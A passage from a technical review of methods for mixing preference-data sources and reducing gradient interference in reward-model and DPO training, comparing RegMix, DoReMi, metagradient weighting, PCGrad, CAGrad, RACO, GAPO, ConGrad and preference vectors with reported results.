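where w_i is source i's share of training, a_i is the score of a model trained on source i alone, and b_ij is the interaction between sources i and j. Without the interaction terms, the formula would always predict the best score from a single source.

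Suppose that on A's test, the specialist trained on A scores 72, the one trained on B scores 60, and an equal mixture scores 58. The specialists average 66, so the interaction is (58 − 66)/0.25 = −32. For a mixture with 90 percent of A, the formula predicts 67.9. If repeated runs vary by 1 point, an interaction estimated from three runs, one per model, has a standard error of about 5, so −32 is clearly negative but −5 could be noise.

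Ten sources require 55 coefficients and therefore at least 55 runs, but the model from each run can be tested on all ten objectives. With 0.5-billion-parameter models, the 55 runs would take about as much compute as four runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, if every run used the same number of pairs.

RegMix chooses pretraining data using regression on small runs. DoReMi instead adjusts the weights while training one small proxy model, then uses those weights for the large model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that this second approach assumes small and large models rank mixtures in much the same order. The survey lists limited transfer between models, data domains, objectives and validation sets as a major challenge. Equal sampling and sampling in proportion to dataset size remain strong baselines.

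*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several data-mixing methods by pretraining small GPT-2 models. The average score on nine benchmarks was 35.4 with equal weights, 35.7 with RegMix and 36.5 with DoReMi. Perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 4.13 with equal weights, 4.51 with RegMix and 3.30 with DoReMi. The researchers' own method did best on both measures. They also say that RegMix's gains shrink as models grow, which is hard to reconcile with its perplexity here being worse than with equal weights.

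Almost all of this evidence comes from pretraining, and results from small trial runs may transfer less well in preference training. In the DPO runs by Djuhera and colleagues, coding pairs lowered Llama's science score but not Qwen's, so a trial run on a model from a different family could have missed the drop.

### Learning a weight for each pair

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tested a related approach on reward models. They gave every preference pair its own weight and calculated how a small change in that weight would affect the loss on a target set after many training steps. This derivative is called a metagradient. The method works as follows:

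1. Give every pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model for one segment, typically 5 to 10 percent of a full run.
2. Compute the metagradient for every weight.
3. Lower the weights of pairs that raise the target loss, and raise the weights of pairs that reduce it.
4. Train the next segment with the new weights. After a full run, restart the model but keep the weights.

The training data came from three sources: 155,577 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 10,000 examples that the site had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the same responses as the human votes. Gemini's labels matched the human ones on 68 percent of pairs. One target set had 3,000 Arena pairs with expert-level prompts. The other, called STEM, had 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs from HelpSteer3 and the Tulu 2.5 preference data. The researchers kept separate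 pairs for testing.

With the human votes as training data, learned weights reduced the loss on the STEM test from 0.663 to 0.557, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice rose from about 0.52 to about 0.57.

In a separate comparison on the same data, learned weights reached 0.578 and beat three methods that use gradients to select pairs: LESS, TracIn (which LESS adapted), and TRAK (a newer method that also compresses gradients).

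| Selection method | STEM loss, keeping 90% of pairs | STEM loss, keeping 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 |

Keeping only the top tenth of pairs by TracIn influence was far worse than guessing. The chosen response was the shorter one in 81 percent of the kept pairs, compared with 40 percent of all pairs, so the model may have learned to prefer short answers. Selecting a small share of the data by influence can thus introduce a new shortcut.

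Driss and colleagues also found that the method performed significantly worse when they computed the metagradient through just one training step at a time. This is the closest available test of lookahead on preference data, and it suggests that the effect of one step poorly predicts the effect of many.

The experiment with Gemini's labels is the most relevant to pooling. When all pairs had equal weight, adding 110,000 Gemini-labeled pairs to 45,000 human-labeled ones made the trained model do worse on the expert test. With learned weights, the combination did better than the human pairs alone, so rejecting the whole Gemini source would have discarded useful pairs.

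In most of these experiments, the weights kept changing during training, so they were not a prediction made in advance. The exception is a set of transfer tests, where researchers learned the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and froze them. They then trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass over 45,000 human votes and 5,000 STEM pairs. The frozen weights beat equal weights at every size. One version calculated each weight from embeddings of the prompt and responses, and it also worked on the full set of human votes, most of which it had never seen. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, so transfer between families remains untested.

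With 77,000 human votes, the method took 58 GPU-hours to reach a STEM loss of 0.635. The compute required depends on the number of pairs and targets, not directly on the number of sources. Optimizing separately for ten sources' objectives would take about 580 GPU-hours for a pool of that size. A combined target would take less compute, but someone would have to decide how to weight the objectives.

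The weights can also overfit the target set. With all the human votes and the expert target, the test loss improved over the first few updates and then got worse. The weights could also harm objectives outside the target. The researchers report results only for the objective they optimized, so we don't know whether the STEM weights made the reward model worse at judging ordinary conversation.

The weights can also be optimized for a target other than a loss. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues used reward models to rank the language models that had written the responses. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.541 with equal weights, 0.565 with weights that minimized the target loss, and 0.625 with weights optimized for the ranking itself. This partly addresses the problem found in the retest of LESS, where a lower loss didn't reliably bring a better score.

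### When the best mixture makes little difference

Sometimes there is little to gain from predicting the best mixture. *Data Mixing for Group Preference Heterogeneity in Collaborative Filtering* (Liu, Kiyohara and Dean, ICML 2026) studies recommendation systems that predict one person's preferences from other people's. It examines whether adding data from other groups helps a model match a target group's preferences. At a standard model size, with 64 numbers representing each user or item, optimizing the mixture didn't reliably help because the groups weren't different enough. It could help in very small models.

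If language models behave similarly, a small proxy may exaggerate how much the mixture matters. Running the trials at two proxy sizes would give some warning. If the best mixture's advantage over plain pooling shrinks from the smaller proxy to the larger one, it may disappear in the final model.

Liu and colleagues also show that the groups most similar to the target aren't necessarily the most useful to add. Their theory concerns recommendation data, but it is a reason not to choose preference sources by similarity alone, whether measured by gradient cosine or text embeddings.

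## What reduces interference once it is found?

Developers can correct the gradients during training, filter out conflicting pairs, or train on each source separately. Studies of each method report gains, but none compares its method with a weighted sum of losses that was clearly tuned as carefully as the method itself. If two sources give the same pair of responses opposite labels, no optimizer can fit both labels unless the input distinguishes the sources.

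### Removing the opposed part of a gradient

Yu and colleagues call their correction PCGrad. When two sources' gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. For source A, the projection is

g_A ← g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

The same step corrects g_B using the original g_A, and the optimizer then updates the model using the sum of the two corrected gradients. With more than two sources, PCGrad corrects each source's gradient against each of the others in random order.

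Take the earlier reward model that scores quality and length, in the version where B's feature differences are tripled. The directions that raise the two margins fastest are a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −6). Their dot product is −9, and their squared lengths are 5 and 45. The projection gives

a − (−9/45) b = (1, 2) + 0.2 × (3, −6) = (1.6, 0.8)

b − (−9/5) a = (3, −6) + 1.8 × (1, 2) = (4.8, −2.4)

The table shows the effect of one training step, with the same learning rate as before and averaging the two directions.

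| Sources | Update | Learned weights (quality, length) | Margin on A's pair | Margin on B's pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gradients | Ordinary | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal gradients | PCGrad | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B's gradient tripled | Ordinary | (1.0, −1.0) | −1.0 | 9.0 |
| B's gradient tripled | PCGrad | (1.6, −0.4) | 0.8 | 7.2 |

When any two gradients are equally long, PCGrad only takes a longer step in the same direction as ordinary training, because the corrected sum is the ordinary sum multiplied by one minus their cosine. Adam adjusts for gradient size, so it would cancel much of this difference. When B's gradient is longer, PCGrad changes the direction and keeps A's pair correctly ranked, but ordinary training also brings A's margin to 0.8 just one step later.

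PCGrad handles contradictory labels badly. If A and B label the same pair in opposite ways, their gradients on that pair are exactly opposed, and the projection reduces both to zero. PCGrad then leaves the margin where it started, while ordinary pooling would move it toward a compromise. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the lowest combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argue that noise from small batches makes PCGrad unlikely to get stuck at such a point.

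*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. PCGrad also depends on the random order of its projections, which, according to the paper, suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Helping the objective that improves least

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) does have an explicit objective. It starts from the average gradient, g₀, and looks for a nearby update d that gives the largest improvement to whichever objective improves least:

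max_d min_i g_i·d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c, from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how far the update may depart from the average. The solution is

d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G_p/‖G_p‖, where G_p = Σ_i p_i g_i

At every step, the algorithm chooses correction weights p_i that add up to 1. In the example with B's gradient tripled, c = 0.4 gives margins of 0.3 for A and 6.7 for B, so the model again ranks both pairs correctly.

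However, CAGrad may protect an objective that the developer cares little about. RACO, Chen and colleagues' method for DPO, therefore replaces the plain average with one weighted by developer-chosen weights w_i, and caps each correction weight p_i at w_i. In their small example, two objectives with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 rank every pair in opposite order. CAGrad gives the minor objective a correction weight of 0.69, so the correction points partly against the weighted gradient, with a cosine of −0.46. RACO cuts that correction weight to 0.05, which raises the cosine to 0.98.

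| Method, after 100 steps | Loss on minor objective | Loss on major objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO improves on CAGrad here, but the ordinary weighted sum does better than both. The weighted sum brings the weighted loss almost to its minimum, which is 0.199 for labels that disagree in these proportions. RACO had the lower loss after the first step, 0.39 against 0.42, but mostly because its correction was nearly parallel to the gradient and so made the step longer.

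Chen and colleagues also prove that, with gradients computed on the full dataset, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the loss has zero gradient. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss is also designed to find such points. If RACO leads to a better model, the advantage must come from the path it takes or from which critical point it reaches.

### RACO's results on summaries and safety

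Chen and colleagues tested RACO on Reddit summaries with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One objective was to match the human quality labels, and the other was to favor the shorter summary. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another multi-objective method, at five weightings from 0.2 to 0.8. RACO gave the best trade-offs on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO also gave better trade-offs between quality and faithfulness to the original post.

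The two labels disagreed on 60 percent of the 92,858 pairs, which limits what any method can achieve. Each score is the model's average probability of preferring the response that the label favors. When the labels disagree on a pair, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the two average scores can't add up to more than 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4. If the scores are equal, neither can exceed 0.7. Their sum can increase only through the 40 percent of pairs on which the labels agree.

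The safety experiments used BeaverTails with instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. RACO again balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better, according to automatic scoring models. The results were less consistent when GPT-5.1 compared responses and prioritized harmlessness. The 24 reported win rates range from 43 to 79 percent, and at least six are below 50. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points, so many of the differences could be noise.

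### Rescaling the gradients

GAPO, described by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It starts from the shortest-gradient rule that MORE uses for reward models. All objectives then improve at the same rate, so one that has nearly converged can hold back the others. GAPO first divides each gradient by a power of its length:

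ĝ_i = g_i / ‖g_i‖ᵖ, with p = 1 or 2

To first order, each objective's improvement is then proportional to ‖g_i‖ᵖ. If two gradients have lengths 1 and 3, their objectives improve equally under the original rule, in a 1:3 ratio with p = 1, and in a 1:9 ratio with p = 2.

With two objectives, GAPO is closer to an ordinary sum than its description suggests. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of length 1 is always their midpoint, so p = 1 scales both gradients to the same length and averages them, even if they conflict. When the gradients are orthogonal, p = 2 gives the same direction as adding them without rescaling. The paper's appendix also writes the update with GAPO's weights applied to the original losses. Taken literally, that version with p = 1 is an equally weighted sum of the losses.

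The researchers trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They then tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF prompts.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
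| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Original shortest-gradient rule | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO beats the original rule on all four scores, although on PKU-SafeRLHF it scores below each specialist on that specialist's own objective. The same two reward models supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so part of the gain could come from exploiting their flaws. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the p = 1 model did better than the p = 2 model and was competitive with both specialists. The model trained only on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the HH-RLHF results measure how well its behavior carries over to new prompts and don't show whether GAPO can reconcile two datasets.

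### Keeping pairs that agree with a shared direction

ConGrad uses gradients to choose the training data instead of changing the update. Li, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *CONGRAD*, applied it to DPO in ten languages, treating each language as a separate objective. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on 100 prompts per language. Each round after the first went as follows:

1. The model writes four responses to each prompt and scores them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair.
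2. ConGrad takes each language's average gradient from the previous round, removes the conflicts with PCGrad, and adds up the results to get a shared direction.
3. It computes the gradient of each new pair and keeps the half of each language's pairs with the highest cosine to that direction.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO and a length penalty.

The table shows average win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o. The models trained on a single language each used 1,000 prompts in that language, ten times as many as the pooled model did. The Gemma results are from round four because the ConGrad model got worse in round five.

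| Training data | Llama, round 5 | Gemma, round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 66.1 | 39.1 |
| All languages, no filtering | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| Random half | 66.3 | 54.3 |
| Half with the largest gaps between response scores | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| Half closest to the shared direction (ConGrad) | 73.2 | 69.2 |
| Half furthest from the shared direction | 64.3 | 54.4 |

The researchers take ConGrad's lead over unfiltered training as evidence that the languages interfere with each other. But filtering by score gap, which ignores the other languages, gives 4.1 of the 6.7-point gain on Llama and 10.2 of the 11.7 points on Gemma. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing unreliable labels.

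The results by language give more direct evidence of interference. In round five, the pooled Llama model scored higher than the specialists in all four Romance languages, including by 9 points in Italian, but scored lower in the other six. The largest deficits were in Arabic (7.3 points) and Chinese (6.6). ConGrad raised the Chinese score above the specialist's but recovered only 1.2 points in Arabic. Each of these scores appears to come from 200 to 250 prompts, so the standard error is about 3 points.

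ConGrad can also remove valid preferences. One pair it rejected favored a Chinese family reunion dinner with dumplings over a banquet with roast beef, and another favored English puns. Discarding such pairs may help the average model, but a similar filter applied to combined helpfulness and safety data might discard the refusals that make the safety data useful.

### Would a tuned weighted sum do as well?

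*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) is one of two papers from that year that question whether special optimizers are needed. It compared several of them, including PCGrad, with simply adding up the task losses, and also used standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout and early stopping. On images of overlapping digits, with ten runs per method, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped and no optimizer clearly won. No special optimizer consistently beat the plain sum across these images, a 40-label dataset of celebrity photos and a set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

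According to Kurin and colleagues, Xin and colleagues found that tuning the weights of the sum could match the performance of the special optimizers. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these optimizers help mainly by reducing overfitting. AutoMixAlign's results fit this explanation, since clipping the loss restored much of the lost coding performance without removing any gradient conflict.

Their evidence doesn't come from preference training, so it doesn't rule out a benefit there. Weighted sums also have a theoretical limitation, because they can miss some of the best trade-offs when the set of achievable results isn't convex. But the newer papers don't settle the question, because none clearly tunes its baselines as carefully as its own method:

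- **RACO:** Chen and colleagues ran the weighted sum at the same five weightings as their own method, which is a useful test. But they also tuned c for each model, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, and report no similar search for the baseline's learning rate or β.
- **GAPO:** All methods used the same basic settings, and the main results don't include a weighted sum of rewards. In a separate comparison, a variant of GAPO did better when the two objectives had similar weights, while the weighted sum did slightly better at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.
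- **ConGrad:** Li, Vu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and length penalty but don't say whether they tuned the baselines too. They tested two ways of changing how often each language appears, which scored about the same as plain pooling on Llama, but no tuned weights.

### Training separately and adding the changes

Separate training avoids competition between sources during training. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two DPO models for each preference, one with the original labels and one with the labels reversed. The difference between their parameters is the preference vector:

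φ = θ₊ − θ₋

They then add the vectors to the starting model:

θ = θ_base + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless

Each η sets the strength of a preference. Changing it takes seconds and requires no retraining.

The researchers trained the vectors on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared the result with two methods based on reinforcement learning and two based on DPO. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. "Refusals" is the share of harmless questions the model refused to answer.

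| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup (reinforcement learning) | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning) | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO (DPO) | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| DPO, safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors (DPO) | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors are the most helpful of the methods compared. They are clearly safer than the other DPO methods but less safe than the reinforcement-learning methods. The comparison doesn't include a weighted sum of DPO losses, so we don't know whether one model trained on both objectives could have done as well.

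The benefit of the reversed-label models is also uncertain. Without them, the scores were 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness. But the vectors from the original and reversed labels have a cosine of about −0.7. If they are similar in length, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either one, so the full method moves the model much further at the same η. A fairer test would scale up the vectors from the original labels to match.

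The vectors can still interfere when combined. The next table shows the results when Liang and colleagues add vectors for psychological counseling and honesty to Llama-3.2-3B.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counseling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful and harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpful, harmless and counseling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
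| Helpful, harmless and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The counseling vector lowers the other three scores, while the honesty vector makes the model more helpful. Such effects are expected, because adding a vector changes another preference's margins much as a training step in that direction would. Training each preference separately lets it develop fully, but the resulting changes can still conflict.

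### Specifying the criterion in the input

A reward model can learn opposite preferences if its input specifies which criterion to use. In the earlier example where sources A and B disagree about the same two responses, pooling gives a margin of −0.15. If each prompt includes a label for its source, one model can learn a margin of +2.94 for A and −1.39 for B, because the inputs are no longer identical.

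The reward model for InternLM2, a language model from China released in 2024, used a different system prompt for each kind of preference, so a separate reward model wasn't needed for each. This adds little computation beyond processing a few extra words of input.

When the developers use the reward model to train a language model, they still have to choose a criterion for each prompt or decide how to combine the scores. Because all the criteria share the same parameters, training on one can still affect another indirectly.

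### Protecting what the model has already learned

A one-sided projection can protect existing abilities when safety training comes later. The developer first collects gradients on general tasks and finds a small set of perpendicular directions, of length 1, that capture most of their variation. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, the corrected safety gradient is

g_safe ← g_safe − U Uᵀ g_safe

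After the protected directions are removed from the safety gradient, a step along what remains does not, to first order, change the loss on any general task whose gradient lies within those directions. But if those directions contained half of the safety gradient's squared length, each step makes only half as much progress on safety, and if they contained all of it, there is no progress.

The protection is approximate because the directions can become outdated as the parameters change, and Adam's rescaling can turn the update back toward them. Storage also limits how many directions a developer can protect. At two bytes per parameter, ten directions take up 1.7 gigabytes for the 84-million-parameter LoRA setup described earlier, but 160 gigabytes for a full 8-billion-parameter model.

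### Costs and causes

The methods address different causes of interference and have different costs.

| Method | Extra memory during training | Extra training | Deployment | Cause it can address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weighted sum | None | One run for each setting tried | One ordinary model | Sources of unequal size or influence |
| PCGrad and RACO | One full gradient per source | Separate gradients at each step | One ordinary model | One source's gradient overriding another's |
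| GAPO | Last-layer gradients and a reward model per objective | Reinforcement learning | One ordinary model | Gradients of unequal length |
| ConGrad | Compressed gradients, 3.3 GB per GPU for ten languages on Gemma | About 10 percent more time | One ordinary model | Noisy or unusual pairs |
| Preference vectors | None, but the vectors need storage | Two DPO runs per preference | One merged model with adjustable strengths | Competition between sources during training |
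| Criterion in the input | Almost none | None | Someone must choose or combine criteria | Opposite labels from known sources |
| One-sided projection | The protected directions | Gradients on general tasks | One ordinary model | Later training that erases earlier abilities |

Computing separate gradients takes less computation for preference sources than for many other multi-task problems. If each pair belongs to only one source, each source's part of the batch can be processed in turn, with about the same total computation as usual. If every pair has a label for every objective, as in RACO's experiments, each objective may need a separate backward pass. Both cases require extra memory to store the gradients, and a full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

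None of these methods is designed to fix likelihood displacement or a shortcut that all the sources share. ConGrad could strengthen such a shortcut. If longer answers win in every language, the shared direction will favor length, and the filter will tend to keep pairs that reward it. The length penalty in ConGrad's training helps against this shortcut, but other shared features, such as a flattering tone, would need their own checks.
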